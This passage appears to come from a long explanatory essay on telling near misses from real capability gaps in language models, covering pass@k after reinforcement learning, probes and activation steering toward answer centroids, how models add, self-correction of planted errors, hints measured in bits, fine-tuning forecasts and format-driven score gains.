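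The results also depended on the limit on response length. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, against 12.2% for its trained version, and their curves crossed only after Yang raised the limit to 32,000 tokens. On 1,060 fresh competition problems with the higher limit, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at between 11 and 63 attempts. For two models with 7 billion parameters, the evidence did not support a loss.

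For each of the smaller models, the losses came from 33 problems, about 3% of the total, that the base model had solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. Without those problems, the crossovers disappeared. On most of them, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, as with 89/125. Yang gave the model the opening of a correct solution to nine such problems from an earlier test. Even with the first 4,096 tokens, only 17% of attempts succeeded.

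*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that such losses can occur because the base model's correct solutions to some problems are too rare to turn up during training. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples eight attempts, all eight will fail 92% of the time, leaving nothing to reward. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that once the language model's strategies have specialised, any update that improves average single-attempt accuracy must make some problem less likely to be solved.

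These results contradict the simplest claim on each side. Crossovers occur, but not in every model, and they can come from a small minority of problems while the trained model improves on most others. The base model's success rate on a problem also doesn't predict how training will affect it. Yang found two competition problems that the base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

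### When rare success counts as capability

Success within a practical number of attempts doesn't show that a model can solve a problem. The estimator cannot multiply, yet it has a 72% chance of getting 347 × 286 right within 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues rely on this criterion to separate base models from a random token-picker like UNIFORM. They acknowledge that UNIFORM would also write a correct solution given enough attempts, but reply that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024.

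It makes more sense to compare a model's success with what guessing would achieve. Suppose a model multiplies two nine-digit numbers and gets the correct 18-digit product once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who knew only the first two digits and the last would have to guess among 10¹⁵ candidates, with about a one in a trillion chance of being right even once in 1,000 attempts. Unless the model had memorised the product or used a calculator, it must have carried out a real method on that occasion. One success in 1,000 is still not a capability, which requires reliable success under some suitable conditions.

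Checking each attempt can turn rare success into reliable success. If a model writes a correct program 1% of the time and an automatic test can recognise it, 256 attempts will produce one 92% of the time. At a success rate of 0.01%, Yang calculates, the figure would be only 2.5%. The test only rejects bad programs, so the model deserves much of the credit for the result. For 347 × 286, by contrast, the checker would normally have to do the multiplication itself, which is the ability in question.

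Without a checker, the model needs another way to pick out its good attempts. Taking the most frequent answer can work even when success is fairly rare, provided the errors are scattered. A correct answer that appears in 5% of attempts will win if no wrong answer appears in more than 2%, but it will lose if one wrong answer appears in 30%.

Repeated failure is just as hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, and a model that solves it once in 100,000 tries will almost always fail all 256. After 4,096 attempts the two are easy to tell apart, because the first has a 98% chance of having succeeded at least once and the second has a 4% chance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore counts a problem as newly within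 a model's reach only if the model failed it in a large number of attempts before training and solves it within the same number afterward.

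## Is the right answer or method present inside the model?

Researchers see only a model's outputs when they sample its answers, no matter how many samples they take. A model that gives 99,142 for 347 × 286 a hundred times in a row may still have computed the correct product, 99,242, at some layer and lost it before the output. Researchers examine the model's hidden states to find out whether this happened.

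Such studies can support three different claims. The weakest is that a probe can read the right answer from the hidden states. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information to produce its output. A probe might find the correct hundreds digit of 99,242 even though no later layer uses it. The third claim is that the model follows a sound procedure, one that would work on other problems of the same type. Showing that the model uses a correct digit doesn't establish this, because it might have reached that digit by a shortcut that happened to work.

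### Reading an answer from the hidden states

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in three-digit addition, probes could recover the correct sum even when the model wrote a wrong one. Other classifiers used the hidden states to predict whether the model's answer was right, with over 90% accuracy. This seems to support the slip reading, because the model appears to have the right sum and then write something else.

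But the hidden states also carry the two numbers to be added, and a probe trained on enough sums could learn to add them itself. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT, checked for this problem. Jin trained a language model on programs that steer a simulated robot, then used a probe to read the robot's position and direction from the hidden states. When he changed the meaning of the programming language, the probe did not adapt, which implied that the model was keeping track of the robot and the probe was only reading the result.

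The model may also have the right information but fail to use it in time. Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University gave models prompts that require two steps, such as naming the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The models readily identified the singer, Stevie Wonder, but went wrong when his name reached the second step too late. A probe that found "Stevie Wonder" would therefore be correct, but it would not show that the model could answer the question.

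To learn whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes too.

### Where an answer appears in the network

Rana, whose recognition test for near misses appeared at the start, also read and changed models' hidden states. The study's 2,256 factual questions share 62 answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. One question was what country Aníbal Ponce was a citizen of (Argentina). Rana gave the questions to four open models and recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt after every layer.

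For each answer *a*, Rana averaged the states of all the training questions to which the model gave that answer. This average is the answer's centroid:

*c*ₐ = (1/|*Q*ₐ|) Σ *h*_q over all questions *q* in *Q*ₐ

Here *h*_q is the state for question *q*, and *Q*ₐ is the set of questions that the model answered with *a*. A question that the model wrongly answered with "Chile" still counts towards the centroid for Chile. Rana then checked, for questions about new subjects, how often the state was closest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give.

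In early layers, this happened for fewer than half of the questions in most cases. The share then jumped within a single layer, which Rana calls the onset layer.

| Model | Onset layer | Closest to own answer, one layer before | Closest to own answer, at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 32% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 28% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 35% | 83% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 35% | 74% |

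Chance does not explain these figures. When Rana shuffled the answers between questions, the share was 6% to 8%, and using only the spelling of the question gave 11% to 18%. A country's centroid built from questions about people also worked for questions about towns and films. It still worked after Rana removed the directions in the hidden state that the model uses to write the answer's name. However, the centroid might represent a plan, formed earlier in the network, to say "Argentina", and Rana's tests cannot distinguish such a plan from knowledge about Ponce.

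To find out whether the model uses its position among the centroids, Rana took questions it had answered wrongly and moved the state from the wrong answer's centroid towards the right one's:

*h*′ = *h* + (*c*_right − *c*_given)

Moving the model's internal state in the chosen direction corrected at most 1% of the errors before the onset layer. Nine tenths of the way through the network, it corrected 97% of them in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. Moves of the same length in a random direction gave the right answer 2% to 4% of the time. The late moves were larger than the early ones, but their size doesn't explain why they worked. When Rana enlarged the early moves in Llama-3.2-1B to 44% of the state's length, they still corrected no more errors than random moves did.

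These results are good evidence that the model uses this part of its hidden state, but they do not show that the right answer was present in the model. Moving the state towards an answer that was neither the right one nor the model's own produced that answer in 82% to 95% of cases. Rana had to know which way to move the state for the Ponce question, and moving it towards Peru instead would probably have made the model answer "Peru".

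### Near misses and gaps in the hidden states

Rana's recognition test, which repeats the question as multiple choice, is better evidence of whether the right answer was present in the model. When a model also fails this test, Rana calls its original error a gap. Rana asked whether gaps could be distinguished from near misses using the model's state at the onset layer, when it had been given only the open question.

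The method ranks all the answers of the right kind by how close their centroids are to the state. The right answer typically ranked first or second in near misses and between fourth and eighth in gaps. The table compares this ranking with the right answer's rank in the model's output probabilities and with the model's confidence in its own reply. Each score is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen near miss will score better than a randomly chosen gap, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

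| Model | Near misses among errors | AUC, centroid rank | AUC, output rank | AUC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The smallest model's 6% is barely above the 5% expected from random guessing, so nearly all of its near misses could be luck. Its AUC of 0.82 counts against this, because lucky near misses would not depend on how close the right centroid was. But Rana's figures imply only about 35 such errors, too few to settle the question.

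For the larger models, partial knowledge is a more serious concern than luck. Suppose a model can rule out two of the four options and always picks the same one of the other two, whatever their order. It would pass the test half the time, not far below the 52% to 60% in the table. Partial knowledge would also bring the right centroid close. A model that had learned only that Ponce was South American might place Argentina second behind Chile without having learned his nationality, much as the estimator knows only that a product begins with 99.

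The output probabilities separate near misses from gaps about as well as the centroids do. In most of these cases, the right answer therefore appears in the model's output probabilities, ranked just below the answer it gives. Greedy decoding leaves it out because it always picks the most probable token.

### Answers that a model recognises but does not give

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) looked for knowledge that is harder to see in a model's output. They trained probes to detect wrong answers, then used them to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, this made little difference on trivia questions that the model usually got right. But gains in accuracy reached 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question where the model showed no preference for the right answer, such as those where it mostly repeated one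 wrong answer and only occasionally gave the right one.

In such cases a model could keep making the same near miss and still have some knowledge of the right answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the model's tendency to produce likely text may override its information about what is true. This explanation is similar to McCoy and colleagues' account of GPT-4's decoding errors.

However, the probes did not work as general truth detectors. On a different kind of task from the one it was trained on, a probe was rarely more useful than the model's output probabilities. Results can also depend on the training method. Subhnil and colleagues' two probes, trained by different methods, disagreed about near misses.

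Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set a stricter test. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks the possible answers. Take every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count the share in which the right answer gets the higher score:

*K* = pairs with the right answer ranked higher / all pairs

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. If a probe ranks the answers better than any method based on the output, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

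One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The researchers collected two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones from Gemma 2 9B's samples and their own data. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs.

| How the answers were scored | Ranked first | Pairs in the right order |
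|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked to check the answer | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on hidden states | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe scored on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama did much better at checking answers than at producing them.

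For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions. That figure fell to 7.2% when they also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. The resampling test would make these failures look like capability gaps.

The 9% is about one in six of the questions with no right sample. A random ranking would do as well if each question had only five wrong candidates, but a thousand samples of a hard question would probably produce many more, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result. The probe's training also makes the result more credible. The researchers used the model's greedy answers as examples of right answers, and sampled the wrong ones with more randomness. If this taught the probe to favour likely answers, it should have marked down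 an answer that the model never wrote.

Even so, recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing right answers to the samples would have raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing them. Hidden knowledge also varies with the test. Rana cites a study that found almost none on MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice benchmarks, where the right answer is among the options given to the model.

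### How models add

A model can also produce good answers by a faulty method. Communications of the ACM describes a model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi journeys in New York. The model gave usable routes through Manhattan, but the map the researchers reconstructed from its hidden states included nonexistent flyovers and streets. When prompts included road closures and diversions, the model sometimes proposed impossible routes.

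Addition is the best-studied case of a method inside language models, although researchers describe it in different ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models. They found that a model represents a number *a* partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles:

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

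Each circle works like a clock face. The one with *T* = 10 shows the last digit, and the one with *T* = 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. The circles and the straight line for size together form a spiral, or helix.

To add 36 and 59, the model in effect turns each dial for 36 forward by 59. On the ten-hour dial, this moves 6 forward by 9 to 5. On the hundred-hour dial, it moves 36 forward by 59 to 95. The researchers suspect that the model combines the positions using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, but they could not isolate that calculation.

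They did show that the models use the helix. They ran a model on one sum, replaced its hidden state for one of the numbers with the fitted helix for a different number, and measured how much this raised the score of the answer to the new sum. In GPT-J, an older open model, this had about 86% of the effect of inserting the different number's full hidden state.

A representation of size alone would not explain how accurately GPT-J adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's internal representations of numbers and tried to add with it. The fit was almost perfect (*R*² = 0.997), but for answers below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. The straight-line method would produce mostly near misses, and GPT-J evidently uses a better one.

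In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe a looser method in four models, including GPT-J. They traced arithmetic to a small set of neurons, about 200 in each of the later layers, and found that most of them follow simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to particular remainders. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, so 158 gets the highest score. They call this a "bag of heuristics", and consider it neither an algorithm nor memorisation.

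Researchers tested the idea by switching off the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems where that rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, which was more than it fell on other problems. It didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. Llama 3 8B got problems wrong because its neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total, not because it lacked relevant rules.

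The two accounts may describe the same machinery at different scales, because a neuron that responds to the ten-hour dial would look like a rule about last digits. But Nikankin and colleagues found some neurons in Llama that do not resemble those in GPT-J, and the clock account fits Llama less well. Anthropic traced two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for a sum's rough size and one for its last digit. The size estimate doesn't have to be precise to add 36 and 59, because once the last digit is known to be 5, any estimate between 90 and 100 is enough to pick out 95.

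### Which near misses each method would produce

Levy and Geva found that Llama's addition errors tend to fall on single digits, and they looked for the cause in how models represent numbers. Their probes read every digit of a number correctly about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes that read the number as a single quantity were correct less than 1% of the time.

Llama was also asked which of two numbers was larger when the two differed in only one digit. If the model compared the numbers by size, it should have made fewer errors on pairs like 121 and 171 than on pairs like 121 and 122. Yet it made errors on 6% of pairs that differed in the units digit, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds.

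Llama seems to use these digit representations, at least partly. The researchers altered the model's state for a number to change one digit by 5, such as from 375 to 325, and asked it to add zero. Llama gave exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, but came close in about half. A random replacement would have hit the exact number about 0.1% of the time.

The table shows the near misses expected from each method for 36 + 59, which is 95. The entries for the heuristics and the two pathways are inferences from how the methods work, not counts of actual errors.

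| Method | What goes wrong | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| School addition | The carry is lost | 85 |
| One estimate of the total | The estimate is slightly off | 94, 96 |
| Separate digits | One digit is wrong | 35, 85, 92 |
| Clock | Answers 10 apart get similar scores | 85, 105 |
| Rough size and exact last digit | The size is off by more than 5 | 85, 105 |
| Bag of heuristics | A wrong answer fits most of the rules | 85, 93, 105 |

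The answer 85 fits every method here except the single estimate, so it isn't enough to show that the model lost a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark faced the same ambiguity with GPT-J. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The researchers first suspected carrying errors. In that case, the answers that were 10 too low should have come mainly from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more. They found no significant tendency of that kind in more than 400 answers that were 10 too low.

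They now suspect that the errors arise in the final stage, when the model turns the helix into an answer. The scores that GPT-J gives to possible answers rise and fall in steps of 10, so when 95 scores highly, 85 and 105 do too. Smaller numbers also tend to score higher, which would explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high. If this is correct, in many of its errors GPT-J has represented the right sum but fails to convert it into the right answer. This explanation is less well tested than the clock, because the experiments that replaced hidden states used only sums that the model got right.

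Remainders may also explain why the wrong tens digits that Bolton and colleagues found in a small Qwen model were nearly always odd when the correct digit was odd and even when it was even. A product's remainder when divided by 4 is easy to work out from the remainders of its factors. For 347 × 286, these are 3 and 2, so the product leaves the same remainder as 6, which is 2. Since the last digit is also 2, the tens digit must be even. A model with this rule could narrow the estimator's 100 candidates to 50 without any carrying.

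These studies don't show how today's leading models multiply, because they covered small or older models that had to answer immediately, mostly with numbers that fit into a single token. A model that reads one digit per token must combine the digits somehow, and one that writes out its working can use a different method. Llama 3.1 8B gets 98% of two-digit sums right, so it can add two-digit numbers, whatever its method, but that is little evidence of how it would handle longer ones.

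### Errors visible before the first written step

When a model does write out its working, the error may be present before it starts. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial school maths problems. Each problem describes how several quantities depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, and asks for one of them. Some of the quantities are irrelevant to the question, and the models almost never calculated any they did not need. They solved 99% of new problems like those in their training.

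Ye and colleagues suspected that the models planned their solutions in advance. They trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the question to predict which quantities the solution would need. On familiar kinds of problem, the probes were right more than 99% of the time. Because the probes might have been solving the problems themselves, the researchers also tried them on a network with random weights, where the probes did much worse.

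They then made the problems less familiar by changing which quantity the question asked for. The models now sometimes calculated a quantity that wasn't needed. In half to five sixths of these cases, depending on the type of problem, the probe had already classed that quantity as needed before the model wrote anything. Across all quantities, the probes were right at least about 90% of the time.

Those solutions still reached the right answer. For solutions that failed, the researchers probed the model after each sentence and looked at the first quantity it tried to calculate before it had the required numbers. In roughly 40% to 60% of cases, the probe had classed that quantity as needed and ready to calculate. Many of the mistakes therefore came from the model's internal plan rather than an unlucky choice of word, but the researchers could detect only some of them before the first step.

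Sampling again may not fix this kind of mistake. The hidden state at the end of a question is the same on every attempt, so each new solution starts from the same faulty plan. A model could therefore repeatedly fail one problem while solving most others like it, as the leading models did in Humanity's First Exam. Ye and colleagues saw GPT-4 make similar mistakes, including unnecessary steps, but without access to its hidden states they could not check whether the cause was the same.

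## Does a little help or training close the gap?

Giving a model a little help is another way to test whether it was close to having the right answer. If a pupil writes 99,142 for 347 × 286 and a teacher asks them to check the hundreds column, a pupil who can multiply will usually find the missing carry and write 99,242. When a small intervention turns a model's near misses into right answers, the model probably had the capability already, unless the intervention supplied it. Showing the model the answer would also correct the error, so the test works only if the experimenter knows how much the help revealed.

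### Measuring help in bits

One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model finds the right answer with probability *p*, its distance from that answer in bits is:

distance = log₂(1/*p*)

A model that is right half the time is one bit away from the correct answer, and a model that is right a quarter of the time is two bits away. The slipping multiplier correctly answers 99,242 for 347 × 286 in 70% of attempts, so it is about half a bit away. The estimator is right in 1% of attempts, so it is 6.6 bits away.

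Telling the estimator that the tens digit is 4 would cut its candidates from 100 to ten. This hint provides log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, of information, but raises the success rate only from 1% to 10%. Telling it the hundreds digit as well would raise the rate to 100%, but the two hints would then have supplied all the information it lacked.

If a solver already makes full use of what it has, a hint worth *b* bits can multiply its success rate by at most 2ᵇ. Without the hint, the solver could guess it. The guess would be right once in 2ᵇ attempts on average, and the solver would then do as well as if it had received the hint. If a model's success rate rises by more than a factor of 2ᵇ, the model was not making full use of what it had.

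The instruction "write out the partial products" contains no information about the answer to this particular problem. If it raises a model's chance of answering correctly from 1% to 90%, that is a gain of 6.5 bits, none of which came from the instruction. The instruction might still have supplied part of the method, which this calculation does not count.

A hint about where an error is distinguishes the two invented models well. If both have answered 99,142 and are told that only the hundreds digit is wrong, the estimator can only guess among the nine other digits, so it will be right 11% of the time. The multiplier can redo one column and should nearly always be right.

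### Pointing to the mistake

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tried something similar with Google's PaLM 2. They collected its step-by-step solutions to five kinds of problem and marked the first mistake in each. They then cut each faulty solution just before the mistake, had PaLM 2 write a different step there, and let it finish. For comparison, they restarted solutions at randomly chosen steps.

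| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers corrected, restart at the mistake | Restart at a random step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 11.7 | 24% | 12% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 5.4 | 44% | 20% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 37% | 22% |
| Arithmetic with several steps | 5.0 | 18% | 11% |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 18% | 5% |

Providing the location of the mistake clearly helped, even though it did not reveal the correct step. But random restarts also corrected more answers than chance hits on the mistake would explain. In word sorting, a random choice would hit the faulty step about one time in 12, which would correct only about 2% of the wrong answers. Many of the other corrections probably came from restarts before the mistake, which gave the model another chance to avoid it. On every task, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the right location. However, each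 solution got only one restart, and PaLM 2 could make a new mistake later.

Models were much worse at finding mistakes for themselves. GPT-4, the best of the five that Tyen and colleagues tested, correctly located the first mistake, or recognised that there was none, in 53% of solutions. Those models are now old, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* reported a similar difficulty in 2025. Most of the models in that study solved school-level problems well but struggled to find the first wrong step in another solution, even with a correct solution to compare it with. A model that cannot correct its own work may therefore be able to do every step but lack the separate ability to notice which one went wrong.

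Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, approached the question from the other side by planting mistakes in good work. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A different model then introduced an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and the first model continued as if it had written the altered text itself. In a second version of the test, the opening came from another model. These are the results on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems:

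| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88% | 11% | 9% |
| Nemo 12B | 88% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 91% | 12% | 16% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95% | 66% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% | 42% | 39% |
| R1 | 96% | 89% | 87% |

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 almost fully recovered. The others lost 62 percentage points on average when the error was planted in their own opening. Gemma could solve nine in ten of these problems, but it usually gave a wrong answer after one step was altered. So a model can have the capability and still give a wrong answer after a single bad step, as the slip reading requires. This does not show that models' natural errors are slips, because the experimenters introduced these errors, and a model's own mistake may come from a confusion that is still there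 when it checks its work. Silver and colleagues also acknowledge that planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones.

QwQ, another reasoning model, recovered far more often in its own writing than in another model's. Whether it checks for errors seems to depend on the style of the preceding text, so style is an auxiliary factor in this test. Some ordinary models also stopped to correct the planted error, with phrases such as "Wait a minute". Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning training amplifies a latent ability to self-correct. The evidence is reasonable for the two 70-billion-parameter models, which recovered in about 40% of cases, but much weaker for the smallest ones.

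Starting from a wrong draft may not help a model much. In *No Need for Explanations* (2025), Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues asked models to correct wrong answers. Llama 3 70B corrected 81% to 85% of the wrong answers to GSM8K problems, depending on the prompt, but it solved 92% to 93% of GSM8K problems from scratch. On a set of competition problems, it corrected 21% to 27% of the wrong answers and solved 44% to 48% of the problems from scratch. The comparison is not quite fair, because the corrections covered only problems that weaker models had got wrong, which were harder, but it gives no sign that the drafts helped.

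### Help from the model's own reasoning

A model's written reasoning can help it answer without adding any outside information. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps. They had five open models reason about multiple-choice questions, cut the reasoning off at each tenth of its length, and forced an immediate answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the models scored 31% to 42% without any reasoning and 49% to 73% with all of it.

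The researchers then replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length. Across two benchmarks, the real reasoning raised scores by 18 to 33 percentage points. Random tokens raised or lowered them by no more than about 4 points, and reasoning about a different question often lowered them. The model's own reasoning tokens, in shuffled order, raised scores by up to 11 points. So most of the benefit came from the content of the reasoning, and little from the extra computation. Extra computation did help when Greenblatt had models read irrelevant numbers before answering, but those were different models and questions.

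This is good evidence that a model whose immediate answer is wrong may still be able to answer correctly. But reasoning could also introduce errors. On GPQA Diamond, models got 7% to 11% of questions right without reasoning but wrong with it.

Ballon and colleagues also took partial reasoning that would have led one model to a wrong answer and gave it to another, usually stronger model. Given the first fifth of the reasoning on GPQA questions, the second model was right 21% to 34% of the time when it had to answer at once, where guessing would give 25%, and 43% to 68% of the time when it could continue reasoning. Given the first four fifths, it was right only 26% to 50% of the time when it could continue.

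These rescues are weak evidence about the model that made the error, since the stronger model may have supplied the missing ability. They also don't show that the partial reasoning was useful, which would require a comparison with the stronger model's success on the same questions from scratch. The decline with longer reasoning suggests that faulty work becomes harder to recover from, although the questions a model still gets wrong late in its reasoning are probably also harder.

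### Missing information and missing ability

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer because it wasn't given information it needed. For example, a distribution contract might define "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit, and elsewhere require the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. A reader who hasn't seen the definition would reasonably think the duty covers similar names too.

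Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, wrote multiple-choice questions about special meanings of this kind. Some came from real contracts, and others from invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. On 761 questions about the invented vocabularies, they compared different kinds of help for DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Text added to the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
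| Nothing | 70% |
| The model's own explanation of the term | 71% |
| An explanation that a model wrote from the source | 95% |
| The original definition | 97% |

The model's own explanation is a useful control because it makes the prompt longer and draws attention to the right term without adding new information. It corrected 86 errors but made 79 right answers wrong, whereas the original definition corrected 209 errors and made only six right answers wrong. The model had lacked the definition and could usually apply one when given it.

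A definition might also give the answer away through its wording. A check for overlapping words found no such clue for 180 of the questions. On those questions, the original definition still raised accuracy from 62% to 91%, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54%.

A sentence or two of information removed most of these errors, although resampling would have made many of them look like capability gaps. DeepSeek got 229 of the questions wrong on its first attempt, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. Taking the most common answer still left 142 wrong.

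On real contracts, which were harder, definitions raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy on 1,500 questions only from 79% to 84%. With the definitions, the model corrected 163 of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The 157 remaining errors do not all show a lack of ability, because some definitions refer to other parts of the contract that the model could not see. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. Language models drafted them, and when two other models checked a sample of 20 contract questions against the sources, they agreed with only 13 of the answers.

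### How many examples does a model need?

Examples are a less precise form of help than hints, because they can either draw out an ability the model already has or teach it a new one. However, a few examples in a prompt are unlikely to teach much mathematics. Alazraki and colleagues gave models eight solved problems with right answers only, with a wrong answer beside each right one, or with a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake. On the competition problems, Llama 3 70B scored 44% with right answers only and 48% with wrong answers added, whether or not the mistakes were explained.

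Across seven models, the wrong answers generally helped more without explanations than with them. If the models had been learning mathematics from the examples, explanations of the mistakes would probably have taught them more. The result fits better with the examples redirecting an ability the models already had. Alazraki and colleagues instead suggest that the explanations didn't help because models imitate them too closely.

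Developers can vary the amount of help much more widely with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used it to forecast when larger models would acquire an ability. They tested versions of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved at different stages of pre-training. With prompting alone, these versions did little or no better than chance on four benchmarks. After fine-tuning, some did better than chance, and with more fine-tuning examples the improvement appeared earlier in pre-training.

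The forecast measures a model's general progress by its pre-training loss *L*, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Performance stays flat until the loss falls below a threshold *E*, and then rises:

performance = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

With *D* fine-tuning examples, the threshold is:

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

The researchers fitted the numbers *A*, *B*, *C*, *k* and α to the results. Fitting the low end of the curve often required only a few hundred examples. The researchers then reduced *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

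The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models crossed the threshold close to the forecast point on all four benchmarks. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked with models that had used only about a quarter as much computing power as the first model to succeed. On the other two, which test everyday knowledge and grammar, it needed models that had used about half as much.

A model's response to fine-tuning helps show how far it is from an ability, but does not settle whether the ability was already there. Snell and colleagues say they do not know whether fine-tuning brings out latent capabilities or speeds up a change that further pre-training would have produced. Their results suggest that the distance from an ability is a matter of degree, since weaker versions needed more examples. Part of the gain from fine-tuning can also be trivial. On GSM8K, a model that always gave the most common answer in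 the training examples would score 2.6%.

The number of examples therefore matters more than whether fine-tuning works. Training GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication problems, as Dziri and colleagues did, looks much more like teaching it a new skill than drawing out one it already had. It is also hard to tell which of these reinforcement learning does, as the dispute over pass@k crossovers shows.

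### When the score rises through format alone

A small change to a model can greatly raise its score without giving it any new ability. In late 2026, researchers had an AI agent directly edit the parameters of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without training it. The agent changed about 0.016% of the parameters, and the model's score on a set of competition problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

*Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026) attributes the improvement to the edit letting the model finish its answers. Before the edit, 93% of them got stuck in loops and hit the length limit. Similar edits to a model that rarely looped barely changed its score. The original result is therefore a good example of latent capability, with looping as the auxiliary factor.

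Hennara and colleagues tested whether such edits could do more. They had Claude Opus 5.5 edit a version of the same model that handles images, and checked the results on test questions that Claude never saw. On English handwriting, the edited model made about 40% fewer word errors but almost as many character errors. The reference texts put a space before each punctuation mark, as in "record, anyway .", while the original model used normal spacing. Claude found an edit that made the model add the spaces. Each missing space had counted as a word error, so the original model had been marked wrong on words it had read correctly.

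On printed English documents, character errors fell by up to 46%, largely because the edited model chose a better output format. The agent could not fix errors this way when the model misread the text. For Arabic handwriting, the agent calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's preferred token would raise the average chance of the right token only from 27% to 30%. One edit made the model's Arabic output more consistent, but none corrected its misreading. Other small models have learned to read Arabic through ordinary training on similar data, so reading Arabic looks like an ability that a model can acquire but this one lacked.

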